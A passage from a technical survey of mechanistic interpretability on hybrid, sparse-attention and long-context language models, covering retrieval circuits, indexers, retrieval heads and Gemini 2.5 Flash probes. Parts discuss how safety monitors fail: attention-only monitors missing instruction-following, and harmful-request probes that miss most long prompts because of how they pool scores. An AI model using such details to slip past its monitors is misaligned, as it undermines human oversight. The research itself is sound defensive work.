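#### Where the key becomes an answer

In Nemotron-H-8B, the key effect peaked just before layer 40, the model's last attention layer. At that point, the transplant roughly tripled the baseline odds of the answer the key predicts. A state copied from just after layer 40 instead favoured the donor's finished answer. Most of the second lookup therefore happens in layer 40.

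The copied state contained a pointer to the line as well as the key, but the pointer had a smaller effect, raising the odds by a factor of about 1.4. When the researchers paired the key with a different value in the recipient and kept the copied state the same, the favoured answer changed to that value.

In Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer effect, though they make up only four of the model's 28 attention and recurrent layers (14%). In the other sequential hybrids, they accounted for at least 88%.

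In all twelve dense models, the key effect was also largest just before the layer where the answer effect rose most. The conversion was spread over the equivalent of about three to eight attention layers in the dense models, compared with about two in the sequential hybrids. This difference may simply be because the hybrids have only two attention layers in the part of the network where the conversion happens.

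#### How the key reaches the attention layer

Kale and colleagues also tested whether recurrent layers carry the key to layer 40. In a run where the key was Alice, they replaced the final-token outputs of three recurrent layers with outputs from a run where the key was Bob. The lookup for Alice fell to 10% of its normal strength, while the lookup for Bob reached 31%.

In Nemotron-H, replacing three control layers left 72% of the lookup for Alice, so the chosen layers seem to matter for keeping her name available. But the control layers produced 26% of the lookup for Bob, almost as much as the chosen layers did. The evidence that the chosen layers supply the key is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the model needs them.

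#### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Nemotron-H has five recurrent layers after its last attention layer. If only attention layers could retrieve information, changing a fact stored in the memory of those five layers should not move the answer towards the new fact.

To test this, Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of these late layers at the final token with memory from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, so Alice was now in the kitchen. As a control, they used memory from a prompt in which she was still in the garden. Both prompts asked about something else, so the model could not have been copying a ready-made answer.

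The exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7 in Nemotron-H, and it raised them in all 200 stories. Exchanging two places unrelated to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06. When the researchers also moved the facts to different lines, the answer depended more on Alice than on the line where she had originally appeared.

Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, down to a factor of 1.3, and three showed none. The type of model does not explain the difference. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning and distilling Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, yet only the 9B model showed the effect. The effect also almost vanished in Nemotron-H when the answers were numbers instead of places.

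These late layers rarely decide the answer, because attention has usually put "garden" several points ahead by the time they run. A three-point lead means odds of about 20 to 1, which a factor of 2.7 would reduce to about 7 to 1. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of stories in which the exchanged place was the top answer rose by 22 percentage points. Both attention and recurrent layers therefore retrieve information in some hybrids, but the recurrent contribution is small in normal use.

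### What the two kinds of memory hold

A hybrid model records the text it has read in both its attention layers' keys and values and its recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave a model some text, deleted one of these two records, and then asked the model a question. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's scores as percentages.

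| Task | Both records | Attention record only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a dictionary value | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Give an item at a position in a list | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Answer in the language requested earlier | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Adopt a persona described earlier | 69 | 14 | 49 |

A model that had read "Answer only in French" replied in French when it was left with only its recurrent state. When it had only the attention record, it replied in English, though it could often name French as the requested language.

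Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention record of one text with the recurrent state of another. The two texts contained different dictionary values and different instructions about which language to answer in. In Qwen3.5-4B, the value in every answer matched the text that supplied the attention record, and the language matched the text that supplied the recurrent state. Deleting a record is an unnatural intervention, whereas the record and state combined here each came from a complete text.

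The division is less clear in some of the nine hybrids tested. Falcon-H1-34B used the requested language 41% of the time with only the recurrent state and 25% with only the attention record, but it adopted personas more often with the attention record.

#### Is the recurrent state useless for retrieval?

The zeros in the table don't necessarily contradict Zeng and colleagues, because the two experiments removed different things. Afendulev and colleagues deleted what the recurrent layers had retained from the dictionary, but those layers still processed the question, so they could encode which entry attention should retrieve. Together, the results suggest that exact dictionary entries are available mainly through attention, while recurrent layers track which entry the question asks for.

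The zero scores on exact accuracy are also compatible with the late retrieval in *The Key Handoff*. A recurrent layer can make the right answer more likely without making it the top answer, and exact accuracy counts only the top answer.

The recurrent state does retain something about individual words. Afendulev and colleagues gave models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" was on them. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes to related words 87% of the time and to unrelated words 10% of the time. The state seems to preserve the theme better than the exact list. This result may not hold for larger models, because Qwen3.5-27B's error rate for related words was 29% with either the recurrent state or the attention record alone.

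A software problem could produce false zeros in such experiments. Many public implementations of hybrids silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the question is fed in as one chunk of several tokens, so the researcher measures a model with no memory of the text. Afendulev and colleagues found this fault in one model and fixed it by feeding in the question one token at a time. They recommend checking, before recording any result, that the restored state changes the model's output.

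### Longer and more natural questions

Most of these experiments used short, artificial lists in which one entry was clearly right. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on six question-answering datasets with an average context of 84,000 tokens. The test blocked either attention or the recurrent state from carrying information from the text to the question.

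Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions correctly when it could use both attention and the recurrent state, 20.2% with only attention, and 5.1% with only the recurrent state. Attention is more important on these tasks, but without the recurrent state the model gave about a third fewer correct answers.

How much accuracy the model lost depended on the question. With only attention, it kept 63% of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text and 46% when it did not. It kept 60% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. A dictionary lookup only requires copying a single entry exactly, so the artificial tasks probably understate what recurrent layers contribute to ordinary reading.

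Hybrid models' reliance on attention is also partly a result of how developers train them, so another hybrid with the same layers could divide retrieval differently between attention and the recurrent state. When the model could use only attention, ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised its accuracy to 25.0%, but when it could use only its recurrent state, accuracy stayed at about 5%. Lee and colleagues then added a training objective that hid the earlier text from attention, so the model had to rely on its recurrent state. This improved accuracy with both available by an average of 3.9 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, and it also made the recurrent state more useful on its own.

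### What survives from dense transformers

Hybrid models retain the central step of retrieval in dense transformers, in which an attention head compares a query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies information from the best match. A small number of heads can do most of this copying. Eight of the 32 heads in layer 40 of Nemotron-H reproduced almost all of the effect that Kale and colleagues measured there. Researchers can still see which token such a head copies from by looking at its attention pattern.

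Retrieval circuits in hybrid models include recurrent layers, so they can't be described mainly as sets of attention heads. In a dense transformer's induction circuit, one attention head prepares the information that another head's query matches. In Qwen3.5 and Granite, recurrent layers shape the query, and attention patterns don't show how. Researchers who trace the circuit back from the head that reads the information have to patch recurrent outputs and states as well. They also can't assume that retrieval ends at the last attention layer.

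The results on language and persona may matter more for safety. If an instruction changes a hybrid's behaviour mainly through its recurrent state, a monitor that covers only attention could detect that the model has read the instruction but miss whether the model is following it. The tests so far cover harmless instructions, and deception may not work the same way.

Some of the difference from dense models may come from training data rather than architecture. Afendulev and colleagues found the usual split between attention and recurrence in Olmo Hybrid 7B. This model has a matched transformer, Olmo 3 7B, so transplanting the layers before the reader in both models would show whether the transformer builds the same kind of address with attention.

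## What does sparse attention change for circuit analysis?

In a model with sparse attention, the step that selects which earlier tokens a head can read becomes part of the circuit and needs its own tests. This step seems to keep most of the tokens that matter, but the evidence is averaged over heads, so it can't show whether a particular head still works.

### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects tokens

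DeepSeek describes the method that V3.2 uses in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For each token t, every layer does the following:

1. A small network called the indexer gives a score to every token s up to and including t.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. All the attention heads in the layer run ordinary attention on those tokens only.

The score is

I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

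The indexer has several small heads of its own, numbered j. Each head has a query q(t,j) and a weight w(t,j) that depend on token t, and all the heads share one key k(s) for each earlier token s. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer keeps 1.6% of the tokens in a 128,000-token text.

The indexer can drop a token that a head would have used. Take the six tokens "Ada Lovelace wrote notes . Ada" and let the layer keep only two. At the second "Ada", an induction head with full attention puts most of its weight on "Lovelace". Suppose the indexer has two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5:

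| Token | q₁ · k | q₂ · k | Index score | Head's weight with full attention | Head's weight after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Lovelace | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| wrote | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| notes | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| . | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ada | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The layer keeps the two copies of "Ada" and drops "Lovelace". Softmax then divides all of the head's attention weight between the remaining tokens. A researcher who saw only the final attention pattern could mistake this induction head for one that detects repeated words.

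### How the indexer learns

DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, which uses full attention. In a warm-up stage of 2.1 billion tokens, it froze everything except the new indexer. For each token, it added up the attention weights across all the heads in the layer, rescaled the totals to sum to one, and trained the indexer's scores to match.

DeepSeek then turned on selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens. The indexer still learned only by imitating the heads, while the rest of the model learned only by predicting the next token. In this stage, the imitation target covered only the selected tokens, so training did not directly correct the indexer when it dropped a token it should have kept.

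A perfect indexer would rarely cost a head anything important. V3.2 has 128 attention heads per layer. If one of them gives a token at least 1/16 of its weight, the token's share of the combined weight is at least

1/16 × 1/128 = 1/2,048

At most 2,048 tokens can have a share that large, so the selection always includes the token. A head that focuses on a few tokens should therefore lose one only when the indexer approximates the heads' attention poorly. Heads that spread their attention over thousands of tokens can lose some of them even with a perfect indexer.

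### Which experiments need to change?

Researchers can test whether a head would have used a dropped token by calculating the score the head would have given it, then forcing the token into the selection and checking whether the model's prediction changes. They need a slower implementation of the model, because fast ones never calculate attention to dropped tokens.

Patching also becomes harder to interpret. The indexer's key and the heads' keys come from the same residual stream, so one patch can change both. Suppose a researcher patches the stream at "wrote" and its index score rises from 0.5 to 2.0. "Wrote" then enters the selection and pushes out the second "Ada", so the result mixes the effect of the new information with the effect of losing "Ada". Patching only the head's key for "Lovelace" does nothing, because the head never reads it. As with expert routing, running each patch once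 with free selection and once with fixed selection would separate these effects.

Gradient-based estimates miss changes in selection, just as they miss expert switches. They miss the indexer's effect entirely, because its scores influence the output only by changing the selection.

Many standard circuit experiments can't detect selection effects in V3.2, because its sparse attention drops nothing from prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. An IOI prompt is a single sentence, so finding that the IOI circuit works in V3.2 wouldn't show whether it would work when the names are 50,000 tokens back.

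### Does the indexer keep the right tokens?

*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed look at what an indexer selects. It adapts DeepSeek's method for Meituan's LongCat models. Its layers always keep the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024, and the indexer chooses another 1,008. The researchers gave a model one prompt of about 6,000 tokens, with 78 lines that each paired a random key with a random value, and asked for the value of one key.

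In layer 26, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the right line on average, compared with 22% across all lines. It selected the key and value more often than the words around them. So it could find the right line among near-identical ones, though it didn't select all of that line's tokens. The missing tokens may not matter, because the average covers selections made for the tokens of the question. The model copies the value later, while writing the answer, and the indexer makes a new selection for each token of the answer.

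Zan and colleagues also calculated how the heads would have attended without selection. The selected tokens included only 56% to 66% of the 2,048 tokens with the highest weights, compared with about a third for a random choice. But the selected tokens held 95% to 98% of the total attention weight, so most of the tokens the layer missed had tiny weights.

This figure is less reassuring for circuit analysis because it is an average over heads. In a layer with 128 heads, a head that lost all its attention would lower the average by only 0.8 percentage points, so a loss of 2 to 5 points could include several such heads. Most of the weight also goes to tokens that the layer keeps automatically. In a LongCat model with full attention, the first and latest tokens held about 83% of the weight. If the same was true of this prompt, the indexer captured roughly 70% to 90% of the remaining weight, which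 long-range retrieval depends on.

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong et al., 2026) provides causal evidence from a 30-billion-parameter model that uses DeepSeek's method. On texts of 200,000 tokens, neighbouring layers selected 70% to 100% of the same tokens, while early and late layers shared 40% or less. Two random selections would share about 1%.

The researchers then removed some of the indexers and made those layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. The table shows average scores on five long-context tests.

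| Indexers kept | Which ones | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | | 50.2 |
| Half | Evenly spaced | 47.4 |
| A quarter | Evenly spaced | 43.0 |
| A quarter | Those whose removal hurt prediction most | 49.9 |

Bai and colleagues also tried choosing the indexers so that each layer's attention output changed as little as possible, but this did no better than spacing them evenly. They suggest that a few critical tokens, which they didn't identify, matter more than the overall overlap, and that small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones. If a circuit depends on one name, two selections that share 90% of their tokens may still affect it differently, because one may leave out that name.

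The indexer's selections also change from one token to the next. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted how many different tokens the indexer selected across 16 consecutive tokens in texts of about 128,000 tokens. The total would be 2,048 if the selections were identical and 32,768 if they didn't overlap. The largest total was 4,486 in one layer and 22,688 in another. So in some layers, what the heads can read at the end of the question is a poor guide to what they can read a few tokens into the answer.

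### Compressed and shared entries

DeepSeek's later models also change what the heads read. In V4-Flash, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the first two of the 43 layers read only the latest 128 tokens. This is a sliding window, and it is easy to analyse because distance alone explains why a head ignored an older token. The other layers have the same window and alternate between two ways of reading older text:

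- Some layers compress the text into one entry for every 4 tokens, and an indexer selects 512 entries.
- The others compress it into one entry for every 128 tokens, and the heads read all the entries.

A compressed entry is a weighted average of several tokens' vectors, but with different weights in each dimension d:

entry(d) = Σⱼ a(j,d) c(j,d)

Here c(j,d) is the number for token j in that dimension, and the weights a(j,d) sum to one over the tokens. One dimension may come mostly from "Ada" and another mostly from "Lovelace", so no single number gives either token's share of the entry. If a head attends to a 128-token entry, its attention pattern identifies only a passage about as long as a paragraph. Researchers would have to ablate the tokens in that passage to learn which ones mattered.

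Each compressed entry is also both the key and the value. In an ordinary head, researchers can patch a key to change where the head attends, or a value to change what it copies. Patching a compressed entry can change both where the head attends and what it copies.

Compressed entries are also hard to move between prompts. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that they are valid only for the text that produced them. Adding one word at the start of a prompt changes how the model groups every later token, so patching works best between prompts of equal length.

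Compression might replace part of the induction circuit. In the 4-to-1 layers, each entry draws on 8 tokens because neighbouring entries overlap, so "Ada" and "Lovelace" always share at least one entry. That entry could record the pair without a previous-token head, much as Mamba's convolution does. Patching the compression step would test this.

#### One selection for many layers

The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has no 128-to-1 layers. Of its 40 layers, 38 use selection, but only 8 of these run an indexer, and the other 30 reuse an earlier layer's selection. The upper 20 layers share one set of long-range keys and values, which the model calculates from the output of layer 20. Each layer still has its own queries, and its own keys and values for the latest 128 tokens.

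This limits which circuits can exist. In a dense transformer, an induction head in layer 30 can use information that a previous-token head added in layer 25. In V4.1-Flash, when a head in layer 30 reads from a token more than 128 positions back, it can use only what the first 20 layers recorded at that token. Patching a shared entry also changes what all 20 upper layers read, so researchers have to patch queries or outputs to study a single layer.

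A single selection error can also affect many layers. The first indexer in the upper half picks up to 16,384 candidate positions, and the later indexers search only among these. If the first indexer leaves out "Lovelace", none of the upper layers can read that token directly unless it is among the latest 128 tokens.

Each layer could relay information to the next through the sliding windows, carrying it further than 128 tokens and up to about 5,000 tokens over 40 layers. DeepSeek tested a shortcut that cuts off these longer relays by rebuilding the window's keys and values from only the latest 128 tokens, and reports a negligible loss of quality. Long relays therefore seem to contribute little in this model, probably because the long-range entries already carry the information.

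### Comparing V3.1-Terminus with V3.2

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, so it has no full-attention predecessor to compare it with. V3.2 and the earlier V3.2-Exp share an architecture that differs from that of V3.1-Terminus, a full-attention model, only in its attention. V3.2-Exp is the better comparison because DeepSeek used the same post-training strategy for it as for V3.1-Terminus, then expanded that strategy for V3.2. V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp perform similarly on most benchmarks, but they could do so with different circuits.

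V3.2-Exp started from the weights of the V3.1-Terminus base model, so each head in one model corresponds to the head in the same position in the other, and their residual streams probably still use similar coordinates. Researchers could find a retrieval head in V3.1-Terminus and test the corresponding head in V3.2-Exp, or try the same probe on both models.

The difficulty is the extra training, in which DeepSeek updated all the weights while selection was on. Several comparisons would help separate its effects from those of selection:

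| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens | The weights, since V3.2-Exp drops nothing |
| V3.2-Exp with selection on and off, on longer prompts | Selection, in a model that has adapted to it |
| V3.1-Terminus with and without a newly trained indexer, on longer prompts | Selection, in a model that has not adapted to it |
| V3.2-Exp and a copy of V3.1-Terminus given the same extra training with full attention | Sparse attention, including its effect on training |

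Adding an indexer to V3.1-Terminus would test most directly whether selection breaks existing circuits, because every other weight would stay the same. It would also take fairly little compute, since DeepSeek's warm-up stage used 0.2% as many tokens as the next stage. If a retrieval head failed in this test but worked in V3.2-Exp, the later training must have repaired the circuit, by improving either the indexer or the head. Bai and colleagues saw a similar recovery in their model's test scores. When they trained it with half the indexers missing, it scored 51.6 on long-context tests, compared with 51.0 for a version with all of them.

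Training a model of this size with full attention on the same data would take far more compute. That control is more practical with smaller models. Bai and colleagues converted GLM-4.7-Flash to sparse attention in 5,000 training steps, and another team could repeat the conversion while training a full-attention copy on the same data. Meituan has released LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, a sparse version of its 69-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash-Lite, but it also updated the long-context training data, so differences between the two could come from the data instead of the attention.

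## Do findings from short prompts hold at a million tokens?

Some findings hold at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but there is very little evidence at a million. The heads that retrieve information from short texts still favour the right passage in longer ones, though they give it less attention. The best evidence near a million tokens comes from Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those trained on short prompts still worked at that length, provided they combined their readings of individual tokens suitably.

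### Why length could matter

Attention spreads out as a text grows. In the earlier example, a token that scored 10 points above all its rivals got 96% of a head's attention among a thousand tokens but only about 2% among a million. To keep its 96%, the token would need a lead of about 16.9 points, because having a thousand times as many rivals raises the required lead by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A head that works on short prompts therefore has to give relevant tokens a larger lead as the text grows, or its output will come mostly from irrelevant ones.

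Long texts also contain more near matches. Suppose an attention head is used to find one name in a large collection of emails, and 1,000 similar names each score only 3 points lower. The right name then gets about 2% of the attention weight, even if every other token gets none.

Vasylenko and Pitorro (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, attribute failures on tasks that need precise focus to this spreading of attention. They replaced softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, and their models handled synthetic texts up to 1,000 times longer than those in training. An indexer like the one in DeepSeek-V3.2 instead limits the spreading by selecting only 2,048 tokens for attention. If the indexer selected the right token, a 10-point lead would give that token 91% of the weight, however long the text was.

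The way models encode position is another difficulty. Many transformers rotate parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so how closely they match depends on the distance between the tokens. Some parts rotate so slowly that they complete only a fraction of a turn over the longest training text, so a longer text produces angles that did not occur in training.

Developers often deal with this by slowing those rotations. A method called YaRN stretches the window of the Qwen3 models from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. The slowest rotations then turn as far over 100,000 tokens as they used to over 25,000. This changes the attention scores even though the weights stay the same, so a head studied without YaRN may behave a little differently with it.

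### What it costs to look

A full attention map for a million tokens has 10¹² entries per head. Half are empty because tokens don't attend to later ones, but the rest take up 1 TB at 16 bits each. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so saving all its maps for one prompt of that length would take about a petabyte.

Researchers can save only the attention rows they need. The row for one token of the answer takes 2 MB per head, or 2 GB for all 1,024 heads, which is manageable. Running the model on a prompt this long also takes a lot of memory. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *DuoAttention* that Llama 3 8B needs at least 137 GB to store the keys and values for a million tokens, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. The weights take only about 16 GB.

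Testing every position separately with activation patching takes one run per position, so a million-token prompt needs a million runs. If only one position matters, a researcher can patch half the text, then half of whichever half had the effect, and find the position in about 20 runs. This search can fail when the text states a fact once in each half, because patching either half leaves the other copy intact.

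### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first described retrieval heads, which copy information from an earlier place in the text. The paper used needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to answer a question from one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. A head counts as copying a token if it puts its largest weight on a token in the needle and the model then writes that token. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle gets a retrieval score of 0.9.

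The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. About 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

Retrieval heads also stayed largely the same after training extended the context window. Llama 2 7B has a window of 4,000 tokens, and another team had trained it further to handle 80,000. The heads' retrieval scores in the two versions had a correlation above 0.8. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this isn't evidence against a shared mechanism, because head numbers are arbitrary.

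The MoE model Mixtral had much the same retrieval heads as the dense Mistral 7B. Unrelated models don't have such similar retrieval heads, so Mixtral's developers probably built it from Mistral's weights. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspected the same when they tried to explain why Mixtral's experts were unspecialised. Replacing the feed-forward layers with experts evidently left the retrieval heads in place.

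#### How many heads retrieve?

The figure of about 5% depends on the definition. Xiao and colleagues count a head as a retrieval head if the model's output changes substantially when that head can read only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. They gave each head a gate α between 0 and 1:

output = α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (first and recent tokens only)

They then trained only the gates, to keep the model's output the same while making the gates as small as possible. The training texts contained ten random passwords that the model had to recall.

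One model with standard multi-head attention needed full attention in 25% of its heads to do as well on the needle test as it did with full attention in all of them. A model with grouped-query attention needed it in 50% of its key-value heads. These percentages are settings that worked, not exact counts of the heads that retrieve, but they suggest that many heads outside the top 5% use distant text in ways that a count of copied tokens misses.

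#### Do the heads change from token to token?

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at single steps instead of averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 did so at least once. Typically, fewer than half of the active heads stayed active from one token to the next.

The researchers compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most often. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.35. It fell to 0.12 with a fixed list of 100 heads, which they took as evidence that even a longer list misses most of the active heads.

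Retrieval seems to draw on a fairly stable pool of heads, about a tenth of the total in Llama 3.1 8B, with a different handful copying each token. If all 13 active heads were on a list of 100, the overlap would be 13/100, or 0.13. The measured overlap was 0.12, so the list contained nearly all of them. The figures for the other four models lead to the same conclusion.

Lin and colleagues also ran each step once to see which heads were copying, disabled those heads, and ran the step again. In texts of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of disabled heads rose to 20. Disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list did less damage, which is unsurprising because the researchers had picked the copying heads for copying the token the model was about to write. The result still matters when ablating heads in a long answer, since disabling only the top 20 on a list will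 leave some of the active ones running.

### Do the heads still find the right passage in longer texts?

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution directly by giving Qwen3-8B a list of links between points in a graph and asking it to trace a path. The model had to find the one correct link at each step, and adding links to the list made the text longer. It chose the right link at more than 90% of steps in short texts but only about 20% at 32,000 tokens.

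At most steps, the right link stayed among the 5% of links that received the most attention from the retrieval heads, but the attention it received fell sharply, along with the model's accuracy. Other heads gave it much less attention at every length.

The 5% criterion becomes easier to meet as the text grows. Among 100 links, the right one has to be in the top five, but among 1,000 it can be 50th. The heads' ranking may therefore have worsened more than the measure shows. But random heads deteriorated much faster on the same measure, so the retrieval heads were still useful.

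#### Boosting the tokens that retrieval heads select

If the heads still find the right link but their signal is too weak, strengthening it should help. Before the model writes each token, Ye and colleagues' method, DySCO, runs part of the model to find the tokens that 16 retrieval heads attend to most. It then runs the whole model, adding log β to those tokens' attention scores in every head. This multiplies their weights by β before softmax rescales all the weights to sum to 1. With a β of 5, tokens that held 2% of a head's attention would hold about 9%.

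The table shows the percentage of paths the models traced correctly.

| Context (tokens) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with boost | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B with boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 57 | 65 | 80 | 79 |
| 8,000 | 45 | 51 | 67 | 71 |
| 16,000 | 19 | 33 | 32 | 46 |
| 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 33 |

At 16,000 tokens, using random heads to choose the tokens raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 19% to 20%, while sharpening all attention equally raised it to 25%. The choice of heads clearly matters. Dilution explains part of the failure but probably not all of it, because even the boosted models did far worse on long texts than on short ones.

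On ordinary documents of up to 128,000 tokens, boosting these heads raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of multi-step reasoning. The same researchers had listed the heads for an earlier paper, using different questions, so the heads evidently helped on tasks and lengths they had not been chosen for.

#### Training with the heads disabled

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) presents RetMask, a method that uses retrieval heads to create training data. Ma and Okazaki identified the heads on texts of up to 5,000 tokens and made a copy of the model without those heads. Both versions then answered the same everyday requests, and they trained the original model to prefer its own answers to the copy's.

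The requests averaged only 64 tokens, yet Llama 3.1 8B's average score on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Scores rose most for summarising and for ranking passages, which together account for over 60% of the gain. Disabling the same number of non-retrieval heads in the copy still raised the score to 47.2, so about a third of the improvement didn't depend on retrieval heads.

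The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker. RetMask raised the model's score at 128,000 tokens from 44.7 to 45.6, but disabling random heads raised it to 45.9. Ma and Okazaki attribute the smaller benefit to retrieval being spread over more heads in Qwen3.

Even the Llama result is only indirect evidence that the same heads work at 128,000 tokens. The training updated the whole model, so the improvement could have come from other components. The gain was also almost as large at 8,000 tokens, which suggests that training improved the model generally rather than fixing a failure specific to long prompts.

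#### The longest contexts so far

| Study | What the researchers tested | Longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy as they disabled more of the active heads | 5,000 tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | Which heads copy the needle | 50,000 tokens |
| Ye and colleagues | Attention to the right link | 32,000 tokens |
| Ye and colleagues | Accuracy with boosted attention | 128,000 tokens |
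| Ma and Okazaki | Accuracy after training with RetMask | 128,000 tokens |
| Xiao and colleagues | Which heads need distant text | Up to each model's limit, including one of 1,048,000 tokens |

The model with the limit of 1,048,000 tokens is a version of Llama 3 8B that still uses ordinary attention. Researchers can sort heads in a model built for a million tokens, but the sorting doesn't show what each head does with the distant text, or whether the same heads would have stood out on short prompts. *DuoAttention* also mentions a context of 3.3 million tokens, but that is how much text fits in one GPU's memory after compression, so it isn't evidence about mechanisms.

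### Probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The test on a proprietary model that comes closest to a million tokens is from Google. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise one kind of harmful request from the activations at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the team built the harmful ones in a similar way.

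A probe of this kind scores each token, then pools the scores into one number for the whole prompt. If that number is above a threshold, the probe flags the prompt. These probes differ mainly in how they pool the scores.

#### Averaging

The simplest probe takes the average of all the scores. Suppose the 200 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is

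(200 × 5 − 800 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.2

which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average at about −0.999. The probe reads the request just as well as before, but averaging hides it.

#### Softmax weighting

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token's score. It computes a second number for each token, turns these numbers into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the scores. Like an attention head, it can suffer from dilution, because hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can together receive more weight than the request.

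#### Taking the maximum

A third kind of probe uses only the highest score, so adding low-scoring tokens has no effect. But a longer prompt contains more tokens that might score highly by accident. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe flags 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens, with softmax weights inside each window. A single odd token is then less likely to cause an alarm, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a real request.

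#### Error rates

The table gives error rates in per cent. The false alarms on short prompts are for ordinary requests unrelated to the harmful ones.

| Probe | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, short | False alarms, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| Attention (softmax) | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
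| Attention, maximum at test time | 0.0 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Maximum in training and testing | 0.4 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.3 |
| Maximum, with 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Design found by automated search | 4.8 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 0.1 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Kramár and colleagues found that the standard attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed 88% of the harmful ones. This contradicts their statement that softmax weighting causes too many alarms on long prompts. False alarms became a problem when they kept the probe's training but took the maximum at test time.

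The researchers set every threshold on short prompts. A threshold suited to long prompts might give some probes fewer misses or false alarms, so the error rates don't measure how much information each pooled score retains. The automated search also had an advantage because it compared designs on long prompts, though it didn't train them on any.

Also training on long prompts solved most of the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones alone. The activations for all the long prompts didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The windowed probe did almost as well on long prompts without this expense.

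The standard attention probe was among the best designs on a set of ordinary classification tasks in the dense model Gemma 2 9B, but the same design misses most harmful requests in Gemini's longest prompts. Testing on short text in an open model would not have revealed this failure.

### Did the representation change, or only the pooling?

Pooling explains most of the failure. The two linear probes in the table use the same training procedure, which averages the scores, and differ only in how they pool at test time. Replacing the average with the maximum of a moving average cut the misses on long prompts from 99.1% to 1.7%. False alarms rose to 13.6%, but a probe that had lost the signal could not keep both error rates this low. A direction learned on short prompts must therefore still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones when the prompts are very long.

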